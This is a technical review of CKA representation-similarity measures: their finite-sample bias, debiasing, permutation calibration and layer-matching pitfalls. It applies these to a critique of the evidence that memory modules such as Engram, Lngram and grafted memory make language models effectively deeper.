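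A layer dominated by a few outlier features therefore has little of this bias. But removing or standardising those features usually increases $\gamma$, which can bring the bias back.

To see how the bias hides a module's effect, suppose two representations are related and would have a CKA of $c$ with unlimited examples. The same calculation gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{raw}}\approx b+(1-b)\,c, \qquad b=\frac{\gamma}{n+\gamma}$$

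If $b$ is 0.976, a true drop from 1 to 0.5 appears as a drop from 1 to 0.988. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that, for uncorrelated features of equal variance and a fixed number of examples, raw CKA approaches 1 as the width grows, whatever the true similarity. With $b$ at 0.976, a layer would count as unmodified under the 0.95 cutoff that Usama and Chang used, even if a module replaced every hidden state with noise. They compared the tokens within one query, so $n$ was the length of the query. If they used the raw formula, some of their high scores could come from this bias.

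The distortion is smaller in actual language models than in random matrices, but not negligible. Tang and colleagues took the hidden state of the last token at layer 18 for 200 questions, in the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models. Correcting for the bias lowered average CKA from 0.718 to 0.646 for pairs from different families, and from 0.843 to 0.801 for the two versions of the same model. In the formula above, both drops imply a $b$ of about 0.2 and therefore a $\gamma$ of roughly 50, even though the layers are thousands of features wide.

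The bias differs between layers because $\gamma$ does. If a module spreads a layer's variance over more directions, it raises that layer's chance level, so raw CKA with another layer can increase even though the two have not become more alike.

### Debiased CKA

Since the bias comes from the diagonal, the remedy is to estimate HSIC without it. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the uncentred Gram matrices with every diagonal entry set to zero, and let $r_i$ and $s_i$ be the sums of their $i$-th rows. The unbiased estimator is

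$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}-\frac{2}{n-2}\sum_i r_i s_i+\frac{\left(\sum_i r_i\right)\left(\sum_i s_i\right)}{(n-1)(n-2)}\right]$$

The first term adds up the off-diagonal products, and the other two perform the centring. The estimator needs at least four examples. Debiased CKA uses it for all three HSIC values in the CKA formula. In the random-matrix test of Tang and colleagues, debiasing reduced the score from 0.976 to 0.001.

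Debiased CKA can be slightly negative, because an estimate that averages zero will sometimes fall below zero. Shi and colleagues show that randomly re-pairing the examples gives an average of exactly 0 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/(n(n-3))}$ for $n$ examples, which is about 0.007 for 200 examples and 0.0014 for 1,000.

Murphy and colleagues showed the difference between raw and debiased CKA by comparing layers of two image-recognition networks with brain recordings from people who had viewed the same images. They then shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the images. Raw CKA was only slightly higher before shuffling than after. Debiased CKA was close to zero for shuffled recordings and positive for correctly ordered brain scans from several visual areas. Only the debiased scores showed the expected pattern, in which early visual areas resemble early network layers.

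Murphy and colleagues suggest that raw CKA responds partly to a general structure that all such brain recordings share. Shi and colleagues' formula offers a simpler explanation. Shuffling a recording does not change its participation ratio, so its chance-level CKA still depends on how correlated its features are. This also explains why random matrices of the same size, whose features are uncorrelated, scored higher than the shuffled recordings.

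For large datasets, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, calculate debiased CKA in small batches. With $k$ batches, where $K_i$ and $L_i$ are the Gram matrices of batch $i$,

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{minibatch}}=\frac{\frac1k\sum_i\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K_i,L_i)}{\sqrt{\frac1k\sum_i\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K_i,K_i)}\;\sqrt{\frac1k\sum_i\mathrm{HSIC}_u(L_i,L_i)}}$$

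"Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?" averages HSIC estimates over batches of 256 examples, going through the test set ten times. The resulting CKA converges to the value for the whole dataset only because the HSIC estimates are unbiased. With raw HSIC, the bias of a 256-example sample would remain however many batches the researcher averaged. Two unrelated representations, each with 2,560 uncorrelated features, would score about 0.91.

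*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) points out that CKA is still biased when computed from unbiased HSIC estimates, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is itself biased. Averaging $N$ independent HSIC estimates before dividing makes this bias shrink in proportion to $1/N$. In the paper's tests, this bias was much smaller than the bias from measuring too few features.

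That second bias lowers the score. Chun and colleagues study recordings that capture only some of the neurons in a brain area. If a researcher samples $Q_a$ features from one representation and $Q_b$ from the other, debiased CKA is on average the true CKA multiplied by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{Q_a}{Q_a+\gamma_a-1}}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\frac{Q_b}{Q_b+\gamma_b-1}}$$

Sampling 200 features from each of two perfectly aligned representations with a participation ratio of 300 would give a debiased CKA of about 0.40 instead of 1. Chun and colleagues derive an estimator that corrects this underestimate, and in their simulations it recovered a true value of 1 even from few features.

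A researcher who records whole hidden states has not sampled the features, so that correction is unnecessary. Gröger and colleagues applied it to synthetic data with independent columns. When the data contained a shared signal, the corrected score stayed near its maximum at every width, far above debiased CKA. To save memory with language models, it is better to use batches of examples and keep all the features. Keeping 256 random features, chosen separately in each model, from a layer with a participation ratio of 100 would lower the score by more than a quarter.

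### The best of many layer pairs

Comparing two 30-layer models produces 900 scores, one for every pair of layers. Researchers often report the highest score, or the best match for each layer. Even if the models are unrelated, the highest of 900 scores will be well above the average.

Gröger and colleagues show that if chance scores vary around a mean $\mu$ with a spread of at most $\sigma$, the expected maximum over $M$ layer pairs satisfies

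$$\mathbb{E}[\max]\;\leq\;\mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for some constant $C$. The layers need not be independent of each other. The square root of a logarithm grows slowly: going from two 30-layer models to two 60-layer models quadruples the number of pairs but raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 10%. In simulations with unrelated layers, the maximum raw CKA nevertheless rose steadily as the number of layers per model increased from 2 to 128. Real models should show less inflation for a given depth, because neighbouring layers resemble each other and so provide fewer separate chances of a high score.

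Effective depth depends on which layer matches best rather than on its score, but chance can distort that too. Under Shi and colleagues' formula, the baseline layer with the highest participation ratio has the highest chance level, so raw CKA is biased towards that layer as the match for every layer of the modified model. Debiasing removes this advantage. The same problem affects any summary built from the most similar layers, including the soft alignment index that Cheng and colleagues used for their memory model.

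### Comparing with shuffled examples

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth with one procedure that works for any similarity measure. The researcher shuffles the rows of one activation matrix, so that its hidden states are no longer paired by input with those in the other matrix, and recalculates the score. Repeating this $R$ times produces a permutation null, the range of scores that occur when the two matrices are unrelated.

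The researcher then sorts the observed score together with the $R$ shuffled ones. The threshold $\tau$ is the score at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(R+1)\rceil$, counting from the lowest, where $\alpha$ is the accepted rate of false alarms. With 200 shuffles and $\alpha=0.05$, this is the 191st of 201 scores. The p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{shuffled scores}\geq\text{observed score}\}}{R+1}$$

so the smallest possible value with 200 shuffles is 1/201, or about 0.005. A rescaled score shows how far the observed one exceeds the threshold:

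$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\;0\right)$$

With a threshold $\tau$ of 0.73, a raw CKA of 0.80 is rescaled to 0.26. If $\tau$ is close to the chance level $b$, this rescaling undoes the formula $b+(1-b)c$. This is consistent with what Gröger and colleagues found, that calibrated CKA closely matches debiased CKA.

A researcher who reports the highest score over all layer pairs must compare it with the highest score from each shuffle. For each shuffle, the researcher applies the same reordering of examples to every layer of one model, recalculates the scores for all layer pairs and records the maximum. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum leaves some of the inflation in place. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles. These take little compute for CKA, because reordering the examples only reorders the entries of a Gram matrix that the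 researcher has already computed. On an older graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per layer pair.

In simulations with up to 4,096 examples and 2,048 features, the procedure kept false alarms at or below 5%. The simulations also showed which other measures have a chance level that depends on width:

- Procrustes similarity rises with width, as CKA does.
- Mean CCA peaks when the width is close to the number of examples, and PWCCA approaches its maximum beyond that point.
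- SVCCA hardly depends on width, and RSA with rank correlations stays near zero.
- Neighbour overlap has a chance level of $k/(n-1)$ at any width, which is about 0.01 for ten neighbours and 1,024 examples.

RBF CKA with a very small bandwidth is an extreme case of the same bias. Each example is similar only to itself, so both Gram matrices are nearly diagonal. In a comparison of image and language models, Gröger and colleagues found raw scores near 1 at their smallest bandwidth, but calibrated scores of about zero. A researcher who chooses a small bandwidth to detect local changes has to check for this bias.

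The permutation procedure tests the null hypothesis that the two sets of hidden states are unrelated. In an on/off comparison, both runs use the same weights and text, so their hidden states are almost certain to be related. Whether the true CKA is 0.5 or 0.9999, all 200 shuffled scores will normally be lower and the p-value will be 0.005. A small p-value therefore does not show whether the module changed the representation. Testing for a change requires a no-change reference, which consists of scores between runs or models that differ only in ways that should not count as an effect.

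A CKA score can be far above chance and still establish little about how two language models are related. In Tang and colleagues' comparisons, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B had a debiased CKA of 0.674 with its own instruction-tuned version and 0.685 with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, from which it does not derive. With 200 examples, both scores are about 90 standard deviations above chance.

### Which findings remained after calibration

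Gröger and colleagues developed the procedure to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that neural networks come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow more capable. Part of the evidence for this claim was that larger language models have higher similarity scores with image models. But larger models are wider and deeper, so chance alone would raise their scores.

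They compared 204 pairs of image and language models on 1,024 captioned images and took the highest score over all layer pairs. The table shows the correlation between a language model's capability ranking and its similarity to the image models. They used only 48 pairs for Procrustes similarity.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
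| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The trend weakened considerably for the measures that use all the distances but remained for the neighbour measures. Gröger and colleagues conclude that more capable models are increasingly similar in which inputs they represent as close together, but not in the distances between inputs. A comparison of video and language models gave the same pattern. All 204 pairs still scored above chance at $p<0.05$ for both CKA and neighbour overlap.

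Shi and colleagues dispute the conclusion about CKA. The threshold for a maximum over layers follows the layer pair with the highest chance level, which need not be the pair with the highest observed score. If that chance level grows faster with model size than the observed maximum does, subtracting it can erase or reverse a real trend. They measured the rank correlation between model size and CKA in four families of language models:

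| Model family | Raw maximum | Calibrated maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

With the layer fixed in advance, at mid depth or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. Preprocessing changed the sign of the BLOOMZ trend at mid depth. After the average shuffled score was subtracted, the trend was 0.70 with the original study's preprocessing, which limits extreme values before scaling each hidden state to unit length, and −1.00 with the scaling alone.

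The two papers also report different effects of calibration on debiased CKA. In Shi and colleagues' results, calibration changed the trend in debiased CKA by at most 0.06, as expected for a score whose chance level is already zero. Gröger and colleagues report that the trend fell from 0.65 to −0.01. Chance similarity can't easily explain that fall, since the standard deviation of the shuffled scores is only about 0.001 with 1,024 examples. One paper calculates the trend across all the models together and the other within each family, but that difference alone doesn't explain why calibration had a much larger effect in one paper than in the other.

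When testing an added module, it is safer to use debiased CKA and to choose the layers before looking at the scores. A trend that appears only in the maximum score over layers, or disappears only when that maximum is calibrated, is weak evidence either way.

### Matching layers between models of different depth

Layer 10 is a third of the way through a 30-layer model but only a sixth of the way through a 60-layer one. Researchers therefore often plot similarity against relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers. This makes the plots comparable but assumes that a deeper model spreads the same processing evenly over more layers. If the extra layers mostly refine the final prediction, the early layers of the two models will match at equal layer numbers rather than equal relative depths. If a module then appears to shift layers "earlier", some of that shift could come from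 the choice of axis. Comparing two models with the same number of layers, as Cheng and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

Runs of nearly identical layers further complicate the comparison. Nguyen and colleagues trained image classifiers of many widths and depths and calculated CKA between all pairs of layers within each network. As the networks became wider or deeper, a large block of consecutive layers that were all highly similar to one another appeared, mostly in the later part of the network. Smaller networks also developed blocks when trained on less data, so the effect depends on a network's capacity relative to the size of its training set.

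Inside a block, one principal component accounted for most of the variance, and each layer passed it on to the next. Removing that component from the hidden states nearly eliminated the block from the CKA scores. Nguyen and colleagues could also delete several of the block's layers with almost no loss of accuracy.

Within a block of similar layers, the best match is nearly arbitrary. If a layer of the modified model scores 0.912, 0.914 and 0.913 against baseline layers 12, 18 and 24, its effective depth is nominally 18, but a different sample of text could change it to 12 or 24. Reporting every baseline layer whose score is within sampling error of the best one shows this uncertainty.

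Blocks also differ between training runs. Every run of a large network produced a block, but its size and position varied with the random seed, and the representations inside it were unique to each model. Outside the blocks, networks of different widths and depths often had similar representations. A low CKA between a model with a memory and one without could therefore be due to unrelated blocks rather than the memory, and a researcher would need more baseline models, trained with other seeds, to rule this out.

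These were convolutional image networks, so language models may form such blocks more or less often. Language models do meet the main condition for these blocks, because a single direction can hold most of the variance in a layer and the residual stream carries that direction to later layers.

The grids of Nguyen and colleagues also had a checkerboard pattern, because hidden states taken just after an addition to the residual stream resembled each other more than they resembled states taken inside a layer. A comparison should therefore use hidden states from the same kind of position in both models.

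### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Two models can also resemble each other because they process the same text. Tang and colleagues tested this with seven pretrained language models, none derived from another. On the last tokens of 200 questions, debiased CKA between the models ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 and averaged 0.69. When they replaced all the weights with random numbers, the average fell to 0.46, with most pairs between 0.31 and 0.54. Because these random networks had learned nothing, much of their similarity must come from the questions and the shared transformer design.

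Random networks can have similar representations because a random transformation can preserve the relations among its inputs. For inputs with $p$ uncorrelated features of equal variance, two unrelated random linear maps to width $d$ have a true CKA of about $d/(d+p)$. With 100 input features and a width of 2,560, the CKA is about 0.96. Because this similarity is real, more examples will not reduce it, and debiasing or shuffling cannot remove it.

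Gröger and colleagues ran a similar simulation, giving unrelated random networks the same random inputs, and calibrated CKA stayed at zero. They conclude that shared inputs produce only chance similarity. The formula suggests that this holds when the number of independent input features is much larger than the networks' width. Real text has strong regularities, and Tang and colleagues' randomly initialised models scored far above zero.

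Gröger and colleagues mention a regression method by Cui and colleagues (2022) that removes the effect of shared input statistics from CKA and RSA. The basic idea is to fit each model's Gram matrix as a multiple of the inputs' Gram matrix and compare the residuals. If each model's centred Gram matrix has a cosine of 0.7 with that of the inputs and the residuals are unrelated, ordinary CKA between the models is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and the adjusted score is 0.

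For text, the researcher has to decide what counts as the input. This choice matters for a lookup memory such as Engram, which selects its stored vectors by the last two or three tokens. If the researcher built the inputs' Gram matrix from those same tokens, the adjustment could remove part of the memory's effect along with the unwanted similarity. Using only the current token's embedding would be less likely to do this. In an on/off comparison there is little reason to adjust, since both runs share everything except the module.

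### Tokens from the same text

Taking 50 tokens from each of 200 texts gives 10,000 hidden states, but these are not 10,000 independent examples. Tokens in one text share a topic and style, and attention copies information between their positions, so their hidden states have components in common.

In the extreme case, all 50 hidden states from a text are identical. Repeating every example 50 times leaves raw CKA unchanged, so the chance level is still that of 200 examples. Debiasing no longer helps, because it removes the comparison of each row with itself but keeps the comparisons with its 49 copies. For random features with a width of 8,192, the debiased score of unrelated data is still about 0.976.

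Partial dependence has a weaker effect of the same kind. Suppose a share $r$ of the variance comes from a component common to all the tokens of a text, and the two representations are otherwise unrelated. With $T$ texts and $m$ tokens from each, debiased CKA is about

$$\frac{(m-1)\,r^2\gamma}{(m-1)\,r^2\gamma+Tm}$$

if the shared component has the same participation ratio $\gamma$ as the rest. For 200 texts, 50 tokens and $r=0.2$, this gives 0.62 when $\gamma$ is 8,192 but only 0.01 when $\gamma$ is 50.

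Even the smaller value would produce a false positive in a permutation test that shuffles all 10,000 tokens individually. This breaks up the texts, so the shuffled scores have a standard deviation of only 0.00014, and a score of 0.01 between unrelated representations would be almost 70 standard deviations above zero. Gröger and colleagues note that their guarantee requires exchangeable examples, and that grouped data need shuffles that preserve the grouping. For text, this means shuffling whole texts, with the same number of tokens from each, and keeping the tokens within each text in order.

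Taking one token per text avoids the problem, as Tang and colleagues did with the last token of each question. Cheng and colleagues used the last token of each named entity, which avoids the problem only if the entities come from different texts. A researcher who wants to use more tokens can apply the minibatch formula with at most one token from any text in each batch. The estimator then never compares two tokens from the same text, but still uses all the tokens over many batches.

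## What has CKA shown about models trained with a built-in memory?

Cheng and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University trained a language model with their Engram memory built in from the start, then used CKA to compare its layers with those of a separately trained model without memory. Layer 5 of the model with memory was most similar to about layer 12 of the other model, and they conclude that the memory has the same effect as making the model deeper. Two later studies draw similar conclusions about other memory designs. The CKA scores support such a conclusion only if the shift in matching layers is larger than the matching method or a different random seed would produce without any memory.

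### How Engram finds and adds a stored vector

Engram is based on the idea that an ordinary transformer uses up several early layers recognising fixed phrases, when a table could supply the same information in one step. Cheng and colleagues reproduce an example from earlier research, which translated a model's hidden state at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" into words at successive layers. At layers 1 and 2 the translation described a country in the United Kingdom. At layer 5 it described the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and it did not identify Diana herself until layer 6.

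At each token position, Engram does the following:

1. It merges equivalent tokens. "Apple" and "apple" have different numbers in the model's vocabulary, so a fixed map gives them the same one. This shrinks the vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens by 23%.
2. It forms two keys, one from the last two tokens and one from the last three.
3. It applies eight hash functions to each key. Each function gives a row number in its own table, and the module joins the 16 vectors it finds into one memory vector $e_t$. There are far too many three-token sequences to give each its own row, so different sequences sometimes share one. They rarely share all eight.
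4. It calculates a gate from the memory vector and the current hidden state $h_t$:

$$\alpha_t=\sigma\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h_t)^\top\,\mathrm{norm}(W_Ke_t)}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

5. It multiplies the vector $W_Ve_t$ by the gate, adds a short convolution over the current position and those 3, 6 and 9 tokens back, and adds the result to the residual stream before the layer's attention part runs.

Here $W_K$ and $W_V$ are trained matrices, $d$ is the width, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gate is close to 1 when the hidden state and the projected memory vector point in the same direction, and close to 0 when they point in opposite directions.

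The first three steps depend only on the last three tokens, so two mentions of "Princess of Wales" retrieve the same $e_t$ regardless of the rest of the text. Only the gate and the convolution can make the added vectors differ.

### Matching layers with the soft alignment index

For the CKA test, Cheng and colleagues compared the layers of Engram-27B with those of the mixture-of-experts baseline at the last tokens of named entities in the Few-NERD dataset. They calculated debiased linear CKA in small batches. (The residual stream in these models has four parallel branches, and the description of the test does not specify how they combined them.)

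They summarised the scores in a soft alignment index. If $S_{i,j}$ is the CKA between baseline layer $i$ and Engram layer $j$, and $I_j$ contains the five baseline layers with the highest scores for layer $j$, then

$$a_j=\frac{\sum_{i\in I_j}S_{i,j}\,i}{\sum_{i\in I_j}S_{i,j}}$$

This is an average of five layer numbers, weighted by similarity. If the five best matches for layer 5 are layers 10 to 14, with roughly equal scores, the index $a_5$ is about 12. Cheng and colleagues found that $a_j$ was larger than $j$ "for a wide range of layers". They say this validates their hypothesis that Engram is "functionally equivalent to increasing the model's effective depth".

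### Comparing a model with itself

Suppose they had compared the baseline with an exact copy of itself. Layer 5 would match layer 5 perfectly, so its index ought to be 5. But the index also includes the next four best matches. If layer 5 scores 1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.82 with layers 5 to 9, and less with every earlier layer, then

$$a_5=\frac{5(1)+6(0.95)+7(0.90)+8(0.85)+9(0.82)}{1+0.95+0.90+0.85+0.82}=\frac{31.18}{4.52}=6.9$$

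The index reports a shift of almost two layers although there is no module and the two models are identical.

Scores like these are plausible because the hidden states often change more in the first few layers than in later ones. *Similarity of neural networks representations* (2026) expresses the CKA between two layers of one network through what the layers in between add. If $X$ holds the centred hidden states at the earlier layer and $R$ is the sum of the later additions, the states at the later layer are $X+R$, and

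$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\|A+B\|_F^2}{\|A\|_F\;\|A+B+B^\top+C\|_F},\qquad A=X^\top X,\quad B=X^\top R,\quad C=R^\top R$$

When the additions are small compared with the residual stream, $B$ and $C$ are small compared with $A$, so the score is close to 1. A run of layers that each add little therefore forms a block of high scores.

*TextNCA* (2026) gives an example from a small experimental language model that updates its hidden states in 12 steps. The state after the first step had a CKA of at most 0.26 with any state after the fourth, barely above the 0.20 for unrelated pairs. But the fourth through ninth states all scored above 0.85 with one another. If the five best matches for the fourth state were the fourth through eighth, comparing the model with itself would give the fourth state an index of about 6.

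The ends of the network distort the index even when similarity falls equally fast in both directions. If similarity drops by 0.05 per layer, layer 1 of a 30-layer model has an index of 2.9 because it has no earlier layers to balance the later ones. Layer 30, which has no later layers, has an index of 28.1.

As long as similarity falls steadily with distance, the five best matches for layer 5 are consecutive layers that include layer 5, so the index cannot exceed 7. Averaging could therefore account for at most two of the seven layers in the reported shift from 5 to 12.

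### Would a different random seed give the same shift?

The rest of the shift could still come from differences between training runs. Within a block of similar layers, the best-matching layer is nearly arbitrary. If layer 5 of one baseline model had almost the same CKA with every layer from 6 to 18 of a second baseline trained with another seed, its index would average 12, the same value that Cheng and colleagues found for a model with a memory.

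If this explanation is right and layer 16 of the first model belongs to the same block, layer 16 would also have an index of about 12, which is below its own number. An index that stays above the layer number through most of the network is harder to explain this way. Cheng and colleagues report that the index is above the layer number across a wide range of layers, which is some evidence for a real shift, but they give a value only for layer 5.

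A second baseline run would show how much of the shift is due to the seed. If layer 5 of the second baseline had an index between 5 and 7 when compared with the first, a value of 12 for the Engram model would be strong evidence of an effect. If the second baseline also reached 11 or 12, the Engram result would not be evidence that memory had an effect. Repeating the Engram run would also help, because a single pair of models cannot show how much the shift varies between runs.

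The paper does not report a self-comparison or a second seed. Its appendices contain the training settings, benchmark scores over the last 10,000 training steps and examples of merged tokens. A self-comparison needs no training. A second 27-billion-parameter run would take a lot of compute, but Cheng and colleagues used a 12-layer model for their design experiments, and training that model takes roughly one-eighteenth as much.

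Another test could use the existing scores to find the five most similar Engram layers for each baseline layer. If the memory moves representations earlier, baseline layer 12 should match about Engram layer 5, and most baseline layers should have an index lower than their own layer number. Averaging alone would instead give layer 5 an index of 6.9 in both directions, because the CKA scores in a self-comparison are symmetric.

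### Entity tokens, fewer experts and training progress

Testing on the last token of a named entity favours Engram, because a table of short phrases has most to contribute there. Cheng and colleagues' own plots show high gate values at the ends of "Alexander the Great", "the Milky Way" and "Princess of Wales", although the model calculates eight gates per token and they plotted the ones that best followed such patterns. The CKA result may therefore hold for entities but not for the other tokens in a text.

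Because every mention of an entity retrieves the same stored vector, the memory also moves the hidden states for that entity closer together. If the baseline needs several layers to group mentions in this way, an early Engram layer will resemble a middle layer of the baseline. The memory would have caused this resemblance, but it could come entirely from the inserted vectors, without any change in what the attention and feed-forward parts between layers 2 and 5 do.

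Repeating the test on other tokens would help distinguish these possibilities. Some shift should also appear where the gate is nearly closed if the memory frees early layers for more complex processing. If the shift appears only at the ends of familiar phrases, the inserted vectors are enough to explain it.

The memory model, Engram-27B, also has fewer selectable experts than the baseline. Cheng and colleagues' larger model, Engram-40B, has the same number of experts as Engram-27B and more than three times as much memory. Comparing the two would show the effect of a larger memory when the number of experts stays the same. Completely separating the effect of the memory from that of having fewer experts would require a baseline with the same reduced number of experts and no memory.

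Engram-27B also has a lower validation loss than the baseline, 1.622 against 1.634. In their tests on long texts, Cheng and colleagues argue that a fair comparison has to match the models' losses, so they included an Engram model from training step 46,000, whose loss matched that of the baseline at step 50,000. They do not mention matching losses for the CKA test. Using the earlier Engram model there would have shown whether the shift depends on how well each model predicts text.

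### Predictions that form earlier

Cheng and colleagues support the CKA result with the logit lens, which shows what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. The researcher takes the hidden state after that layer and applies the step that normally converts the final hidden state into scores for the next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence then measures how far this early prediction $p_\ell$ is from the model's final one:

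$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{final}}\,\|\,p_\ell)=\sum_v p_{\text{final}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{final}}(v)}{p_\ell(v)}$$

The sum runs over all possible next tokens $v$. If the final prediction gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, an early prediction of 0.5 and 0.5 has a divergence of 0.19, and one of 0.7 and 0.3 has a divergence of 0.03.

Both Engram models had lower divergences than the baseline, and the gap was largest in the early layers. Unlike the CKA test, this comparison is only between each model and its own final prediction, so it does not require matching layers between models and is not affected by the problems with the soft alignment index.

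However, a table indexed by the last two or three tokens can predict the next token directly. After "Princess of", for example, the stored vector can raise the score for "Wales". Simple language models have long predicted text from counts of short token sequences. If Engram's tables learned to do something similar, the logit lens would show good predictions soon after layer 2, even if the other layers processed the text as before. Removing the memory's direct contribution from the hidden states before applying the logit lens would show how much of the improvement depends on that contribution.

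The two kinds of evidence agree, but both results could come from a stored vector that encodes a phrase's identity and likely continuation. Earlier predictions show that useful information arrives sooner, but not that the later layers do different work as a result.

### Lngram and the missing layer

Zheng and colleagues repeated both analyses on Lngram, which uses the model's hidden states rather than its tokens as keys. The module projects each hidden state to 1,024 numbers and records whether each number is positive. It groups these yes-or-no results in fours to form 256 symbols, each with 16 possible values. Two or three successive values of a symbol identify a row in a table. There are few enough combinations for each to have its own row, so Lngram needs no hashing.

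The Lngram experiments used 24-layer models with about 2 billion parameters, trained on 35 billion tokens, with the memory inserted at layers 2 and 12. In the logit-lens test, Lngram's divergence was higher than the baseline's at layer 1 but lower in most middle and later layers. In the CKA test, the soft alignment index was higher than the layer number for most layers, by about 2 to 3 in several middle layers.

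A shift of this size is much closer to what the index can produce by itself. When similarity falls steadily with distance, averaging the $k$ best matches can shift the index by up to $(k-1)/2$ layers, which is 2 for $k=5$ and 3 for $k=7$. The ends of the network should not affect the middle layers much, but a block of similar layers still could. Zheng and colleagues list only one random seed and do not state which $k$ they used or which text they ran the models on. Without a self-comparison, a shift of 2 or 3 layers is weak evidence.

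They also tried a more direct test. If the memory replaces some of the work of early layers, a model with memory should be able to manage with fewer of them. They trained a 23-layer version of Lngram and compared it with the 24-layer models:

| Model | HellaSwag | MMLU | SciQ | WinoGrande | PIQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 24 layers | 43.94 | 24.35 | 68.30 | 52.72 | 68.01 | 51.46 |
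| Engram, 24 layers | 44.18 | 25.02 | 69.80 | 53.83 | 68.44 | 52.25 |
| Lngram, 24 layers | 44.81 | 26.19 | 71.00 | 53.12 | 69.26 | 52.88 |
| Lngram, 23 layers | 44.75 | 23.00 | 70.80 | 54.38 | 67.40 | 52.07 |

The 23-layer model had a higher average score than the 24-layer baseline, despite having slightly fewer parameters. Zheng and colleagues say that memory can substitute for depth in handling some local patterns but cannot fully replace it, citing the model's lower scores on MMLU and PIQA.

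The comparison lacks a 23-layer model without memory. Any addition that raised the average by more than losing one layer lowers it would pass this test, whether or not it had anything to do with depth. Memory compensates for missing depth only if losing a layer does less harm to a model with memory than to one without. Lngram lost 0.81 points with one layer fewer. If the baseline would have lost 2 points, the memory does compensate, but if it would have lost only 0.3, the model with memory relies on its depth even more than the baseline does.

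Most of the 0.81 points came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options on which all of these models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Without MMLU, the loss is 0.2 points. Differences this small could easily come from the random seed. Zheng and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for their main comparison between the 24-layer models, but they did so by resampling test questions, which does not measure how much scores vary between training runs.

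Removing a single layer is also a weak test of a claimed gain of 2 to 3 layers. Training 22-layer and 21-layer models, each with and without the memory, would test the claim much better.

Another possible explanation for the shift is that the memory mainly helps a model learn local patterns sooner. When Zheng and colleagues trained their 2-billion-parameter models on 140 billion tokens instead of 35 billion, Lngram's average advantage on the four benchmarks common to both experiments fell from 1.45 points to 0.46. They suggest that the baseline had more time to learn local patterns in its ordinary weights. If this explanation is right, the CKA shift could also shrink with longer training. Repeating the CKA test on the models trained on 140 billion tokens would show whether it does.

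### Similarity to the model that supplied the memory

Engram and Lngram learn their tables during training. In *Memory Grafting*, Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2026) instead filled a table with hidden states from a larger pretrained model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They ran this model separately on each of the million most frequent sequences of two, three and four tokens, and stored the last token's hidden states at layers 8 and 24.

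The smaller model looks up the longest stored sequence that matches the most recent tokens. Trained projections and a gate then adapt that sequence's stored vector and add it to the residual stream. The stored vectors come from Qwen and stay frozen during training. If no sequence matches, the model uses an ordinary Engram table.

In models with 2.8 billion trainable parameters, grafted memory raised the average score on nine benchmarks to 53.86, from 51.95 for the baseline and 52.43 for Engram. Cheng, Guan and colleagues then used CKA to find the layer in each small model that was most similar to each Qwen layer. Deep Qwen layers matched shallower layers in the model with grafted memory than in the baseline or the Engram model. They describe this pattern in words and heatmaps but give no CKA scores. They conclude that the small model's shallow layers "exhibit functions similar to the deep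 Qwen representations".

There is a simpler explanation, which is that the small model contains vectors from Qwen, so it resembles Qwen. Suppose its own hidden states are unrelated to Qwen's, with a CKA of 0. A module then adds a copy of Qwen's states in directions that the small model does not otherwise use. If the two sets of states have Gram matrices of equal size and the module multiplies the copy by $g$, the new CKA with Qwen is

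$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{g^2}{\sqrt{1+g^4}}$$

The score is 0.24 for $g=0.5$, 0.71 for $g=1$ and 0.97 for $g=2$. The small model's own processing has not changed, and later layers could ignore the copy without lowering the score.

The actual case is less extreme because Qwen produced the stored vectors from isolated phrases, so they lack the context that its hidden states contain when it reads a full text. Cheng, Guan and colleagues also tested a version that used only vectors from Qwen's layer 6, inserted at the first layer of the small model. This version too was more similar to deeper Qwen layers than the baselines were. The added vectors could still be the whole explanation, even though they came from an early layer, because layers within one model often resemble each other. Vectors from layer 6 could therefore also increase the similarity to layers well above it.

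Cheng, Guan and colleagues had also trained versions with vectors from DeepSeek-V2-Lite and GLM-4.7-Flash, which could help separate the explanations. If a model with DeepSeek vectors also became more similar to the deep layers of Qwen, copying from Qwen could not be the reason. They could also restrict the comparison to tokens for which the small model found no stored sequence. The hidden states of those tokens receive no vector directly from Qwen, although attention can still carry information to them from earlier tokens.

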